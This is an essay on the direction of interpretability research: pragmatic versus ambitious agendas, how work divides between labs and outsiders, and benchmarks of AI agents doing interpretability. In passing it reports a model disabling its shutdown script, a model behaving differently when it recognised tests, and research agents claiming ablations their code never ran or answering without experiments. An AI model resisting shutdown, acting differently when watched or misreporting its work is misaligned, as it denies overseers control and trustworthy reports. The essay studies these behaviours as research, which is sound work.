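Nanda also warns newcomers about fads. In his account, a line of research is popular for a year or so and makes some progress, then runs into its limits, and experienced researchers lose interest. Newcomers learn the field from papers published during the boom, so they often join as others leave. His main recent example is small improvements to sparse autoencoders, including some in papers he co-wrote. He suggests that newcomers instead study reasoning models, models with deliberately planted flaws, or automated interpretability. He admits that many of his examples are his own work, so beginners who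 follow his advice may be joining another fad, only at an earlier stage.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also changed its work. It had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely trying to make them reproduce a model's activations more accurately. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda said he learned little in the first half of 2024 because it was unclear whether better scores made the method more useful. The team learned more when it tried the method on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders did well when the researchers didn't know what they were looking for, but did worse than probes and steering vectors when they did.

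The team therefore dropped its aim of reverse-engineering models as completely as possible and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as preventing a model from recognising tests. They then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first. They can also explore freely, but after about two weeks they look for a task that shows whether they have found anything true and useful.

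Nanda's favourite example is Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Subtracting a simple steering vector was enough to raise the rate of misbehaviour in the tests from 0% to about 8%. Nanda said that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this. That seems a little unfair, because subtracting a vector works only if the model represents the idea as a direction in its activations, and basic research such as the Othello studies gave people reason to expect that.

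A study of Gemini 2.5 Pro used even simpler methods. While solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal, the model sometimes disabled its shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the instructions that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. An outsider who could read the model's reasoning could have done the same. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally, but the DeepMind team couldn't investigate because those models are closed to outsiders, including employees of other labs.

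The team thinks its approach may help people outside the companies even more, because simple methods need less computing power and software. The methods do need less of both, but outside researchers can't always study the same problems, since the Sonnet 4.5 experiment needed access that only Anthropic had.

The team is more doubtful about very small models. It wants a better justification for projects on toy models or GPT-2 small because it thinks researchers can easily end up explaining a quirk that larger models don't share. The evidence is mixed. Circuits for a few simple tasks were similar in Pythia models of different sizes, but circuits also varied with a model's design.

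### The case for curiosity

Bau (2025) replied in *In Defense of Curiosity* with a story about glassmaking. In 1600, craftsmen on the Venetian island of Murano were grinding fine glass into lenses for spectacles, which were immediately useful. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to make a telescope, and Venice's senators doubled his salary because the telescope showed distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw moons beside Jupiter.

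Bau's own group does practical work on censorship and hidden objectives in models. He thinks the most important research would help people learn from AI, as in a study where grandmasters learned new chess ideas found inside the program AlphaZero. But he also wants researchers to ask what thinking and meaning are, even if nobody can say how the answers would be useful.

A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, because he had long wondered about the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised story fits the DeepMind team's advice fairly well, since the team also wants curious people to start somewhere promising. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long to continue without a result. Galileo's case can't settle that, because it is one famous success and people rarely tell stories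 about searches that found nothing.

Other critics worry that if task scores decide which projects continue, researchers may gradually stop doing projects that explain something about a model without beating a prompt. Under the pragmatic approach, methods that use a model's internals have to compete with prompting, which takes less work, so these projects look like failures.

The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can be a prediction. Researchers who think they understand a mechanism can predict what an intervention will do and check. Much basic research meets that standard. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's work on Othello would meet it, because adding their "mine" and "yours" directions changed the model's moves as they expected. The critics' concern is still reasonable, because a reviewer can judge a benchmark score faster than an unfamiliar prediction.

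### The case for complete understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the aim that DeepMind's team dropped. Gao, a co-founder of EleutherAI, now works on interpretability at OpenAI. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information and can easily mislead the programmer. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals several false assumptions at once.

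Gao also argues that understanding stays useful longer than a fix does. If a safety method works for unknown reasons, nobody can tell when it will stop working, and future AI may be very different from current models.

He thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. They can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations and see how much its performance drops. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check that the behaviour survives. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small predicts the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

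This comparison unfairly favours the newer work, because Gao's team trained its own models to be easy to interpret, whereas GPT-2 was an ordinary model. Gao acknowledges this, and that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest available tests. He next aims to build a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1. GPT-1 had about 117 million parameters, so some university groups could afford to work towards the same goal.

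One reader replied that full understanding is impossible, because a model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind, and that a more modest aim would just be pragmatic interpretability. Another supported Gao, arguing that if developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector, it may learn to hide the problem, whereas developers who understand the cause can fix it directly. In their survey, Barez and colleagues similarly rate ambitious interpretability as slow and hard to scale but highly robust to deception by a model, and pragmatic interpretability as quick and scalable but only moderately robust. These ratings are judgements, and no ambitious method has yet been good enough to test them on a frontier model.

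### Usefulness as a standard

Gao works at a lab, and much of the pressure for practical results comes from universities, so this is not a dispute between labs and outsiders. Potts wrote in 2025 that interpretability researchers were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposed a standard that might win over the sceptics. Eleven of its 12 authors gave university affiliations, and the other was at Google DeepMind.

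They call interpretability research actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside the field that they would not otherwise have made. They judge it on how precisely it specifies the action and how well that action has been tested. Findings about induction heads, for example, influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. In robotics, researchers traced a model's behaviour to its training examples, removed the harmful ones, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

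Orgad and colleagues think such cases are rare because reviewers reward new methods and may dismiss applications as engineering. Many studies also use simplified tasks and small models. Most methods need access to weights, but the models people worry about most are often closed. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. That figure is weak evidence about the whole field, because people had chosen to submit to a workshop on this subject and one critical reviewer was enough for a submission to be counted.

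In their checklist, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to name a problem and an audience, propose an action, try it themselves, compare it with prompting and fine-tuning, and use large models and realistic data. Outsiders can easily afford the comparisons, but they will find it harder to use large models and realistic data. Work on the addition network would not have met that requirement. Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory work remains essential and that not every paper has to be actionable. But if conference reviewers adopt the checklist, many will probably treat it as a requirement.

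### Six kinds of question

The best division of labour depends on what each question requires. The table uses the prices and access of late 2026.

| Question | Computing | Access | Does independence from the developer matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does a tiny network solve its task? | Minutes to hours on one GPU | None, as researchers train the network | Hardly |
| Does a method work as claimed? | Usually hours to days on one GPU | Open weights and the method's code or dictionaries | Yes, as its inventors have a stake in the answer |
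| How do mechanisms form during training? | Little with saved checkpoints, or about $2,300 to train a model with 1 billion parameters | Checkpoints, ideally with training data | Somewhat |
| How do open reasoning models reach their answers? | Days on one GPU | Open weights | Somewhat |
| Why does a deployed closed model behave well in tests? | Modest for probes and steering | Activations, which only the developer can provide | Very much |
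| What does a very large dictionary contain? | About $1,000 for a cross-layer transcoder on an 8-billion-parameter model, and far more for a frontier model | Weights | Little for building it, more for testing it |

Checking whether interpretability methods work suits outside researchers best. It is cheap, open models are good enough for most of it, and a lab that has worked on a method for a year is badly placed to judge it. University groups and EleutherAI, for example, led the main tests of sparse autoencoders. Reasoning models are also a good subject. Nanda thought in 2025 that the field was neglecting them, and new open ones keep appearing, so an outsider can be the first to study something without owning many GPUs.

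Theory based on tiny networks is the cheapest work, and almost anyone can repeat it. Its findings may not apply to larger models, so a project is much more valuable if it ends with a prediction that someone can test on one. Studies of training depend on the few developers who share checkpoints. Barez and colleagues note that checkpoints are still hard to obtain, and without EleutherAI's Pythia models there would be much less of this work.

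Independence matters most in audits of closed models, but this is also the work outsiders are least able to do. Training very large dictionaries suits the labs, which have the hardware and can release the results. Gemma Scope was a good division of labour, because Google DeepMind paid for the training and outsiders then found out how useful the dictionaries were.

### What sets the agenda

Lack of resources better explains which questions outsiders avoid than which they choose. Thousands of projects are affordable, and their costs differ too little to explain why so many people chose the same ones. Interest in sparse autoencoders rose and fell within about two years, while the rental price of older GPUs barely changed. Participants in Europe's eDIF pilot mostly chose small models even though a large one was free.

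Labs' publications seem to matter more, judging by the many follow-ups to Anthropic's first study of sparse autoencoders. Free releases from labs, such as Gemma Scope, also make some subjects much cheaper to study than others. Researchers with small budgets may therefore be choosing sensibly when they seem to be following fashion.

Mentors and programmes also strongly influence which questions outside researchers choose. Many fellows choose from projects that mentors pitch, and interpretability's share of MATS fell after the programme decided it was too large. Nanda's change of mind may have a similar effect, since he selects and trains many newcomers and runs a team at a lab. His team wants somewhat more pragmatic work, but a beginner could easily miss that it also thinks part of the field should ideally keep doing curiosity-driven basic science.

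Nobody has measured these influences separately. A funder could test the effect of computing budgets by giving a random half of its grantees ten times the usual amount and comparing the two groups' research topics a year later. The eDIF pilot suggests that many grantees with the larger budget would keep studying much the same questions.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

AI agents could change this division of labour because they can already run the short, cheap experiments that outsiders specialise in. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls the field "a dream problem for research agents". The experiments need only a model and a computer, many tools already exist, and an agent can test a claim by changing the model. Tan said the bottleneck had already moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work.

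*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task that a student might do on Neuronpedia. The agent gets a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and must find the item that best represents it in a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 items. It writes test sentences, sees which items respond, compares the candidates and submits one. The team ran ten agents three times on each of 20 concepts and compared their choices with items that experts had chosen.

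One score measures how prominent the item is among all the active items when the model reads text containing the concept:

prominence = 100 × 2e / (a + e)

Here e is the average rank of the expert's item and a is the average rank of the agent's. If the expert's item is the 10th most active on average and the agent's is the 90th, the score is 100 × 20/100, or 20. The other scores measure how well the item separates the concept from similar text, and how much adding it to the activations makes the model express the concept.

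| Score | Best agent | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence | 75.4 | 100 |
| Separation | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of the three | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The best agent differs from row to row. Kimi K3 had the highest average, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.

Some of the agents' work was good. While looking for an item about cats, Opus 5 found one that responded strongly to sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that the item responded to both, and rejected it because it was detecting the letters "cat". But agents also misread their own measurements. In the Portuguese task, Opus 5 submitted an item that had responded more strongly to an English translation (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81). Another agent, GLM-5.2, was looking for an item that detected descriptions of symptoms, and dismissed as negligible its item's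 strong response to a medical history that mentioned no symptoms.

Part of the gap in the average score comes from the scoring method, which measures prominence against the expert's own choice. In the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol got only 4.0 for prominence, yet its item steered the model slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0). The gap in steering is more convincing, and it matters more because steering tests whether an item affects what the model does.

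### Right answers without experiments

Explaining a circuit takes more steps than finding one item. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested language model agents on 84 small networks that earlier researchers had built from short programs, so the right explanations were known. One network outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For each test, an agent got the network, five example inputs and outputs, and a list of the parts that mattered. It had to work out what each part did and what the whole network was for.

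Khan and colleagues made the agent follow a fixed procedure. For each part, it recorded activations, proposed a role and tested the idea by intervening on the part. If the test refuted the idea, the agent tried again, up to three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted 79% of the parts correctly into five categories. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at identifying the network's task, scoring 83%. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error, compared with 93% for Claude.

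The ranking changed when Khan and colleagues tested three of the agents on a real model, Llama 3 8B. They gave the agents ten parts of the model that other researchers had linked to adding three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly and two partly. Gemini got seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. One circuit is too little evidence to rank the models, but the result suggests that success on small artificial networks does not reliably predict success on natural ones.

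The most worrying result came from Claude Code, a general-purpose agent that used the same Claude model without the fixed procedure. It intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases. In 12 it only observed activations, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. It still identified the task about 77% of the time, as often as the agent that followed the procedure, so a correct answer doesn't prove that an agent did the experiment.

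Well-known circuits make this problem worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that an agent seemed competitive with human experts on six published circuits, but may have remembered or guessed the published findings. The experts' explanations were also sometimes incomplete, so an agent that found something new could be scored lower for it. Khan and colleagues left out two famous circuits because they worried about memorisation.

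Chenhao Tan's team checks the work that led to the answer. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), human-written projects passed an average of 78.9% of the items on a checklist, compared with 75.0% for agents' replications and 75.7% for agents' open-ended projects. The averages are close, but the agents failed the item on statistical significance every time, while the human projects passed it 60% of the time. In his talk, Tan also described agents that reported removing parts of a model to test them when their code had not removed anything.

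Agents have also attempted whole research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two, including one on representing personality traits in a model's weights. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed GPU problems, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, with only logistical help from people. Human experts criticized one paper for drawing a sweeping conclusion from limited experiments and the other for not making clear why its question mattered.

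### What the agents cost

In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents tried to rediscover published findings about language models, and the experiments were cheap. An agent based on GPT-5 scored 41.9 out of 100 for a total of $2.21, while Claude Code scored 46.7 for $12.67.

Those models are now old, and the interpretability tests didn't include the newest models. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), which covers other sciences. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 72% of its attempts, at $14.63 per success, and Opus 5.5 in 67%, at $14.41. The small GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in only 28% but cost $1.38 per success. On Tan, He and colleagues' task, agents' scores rose with the models' general ability, so newer models would probably do better at interpretability too.

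### What is left for students

At these prices, a student could afford far more experiments than anyone could run by hand. Nanda wrote in 2025 that his fellows had improved strikingly within six months, and he attributed much of the improvement to better language models for coding.

The student's time is now the tighter limit. In *The Story is Not the Science*, reviewing one open-ended project took 2.3 hours, so a student who did nothing else could check about 17 in a 40-hour week. The agent's work on those 17 projects would cost about $250, at around $15 each. Beyond that point, running more agents would only add unchecked results.

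Human checking also takes a lot of work. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random share of machine-written explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automatic checks flagged. For one dictionary of 131,072 items, that would be about 6,550 explanations, or about 550 hours at five minutes each. Outsiders could do much of this, and their independence would make the results more believable.

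But people learn to check experiments partly by doing them, and students will be tempted to hand a project of one to five days to an agent. A student who has never been misled by a probe's results may not notice when an agent has been. Small projects also help beginners get noticed. Nanda's application task, for example, will be a weaker test of applicants if an agent can do most of it. None of these experiments measured what students learn when they work with agents, so the size of the loss is unknown.

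Agents probably help experienced students a great deal and beginners much less. They may also make fads worse. The evidence review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. If thousands of students ask the same few models what to study, many will get similar suggestions.

Programmes can respond by changing the exercises. A beginner could explain one of Khan and colleagues' 84 networks by hand and then look up the answer, or take an agent's finished project and look for the experiment it never ran.
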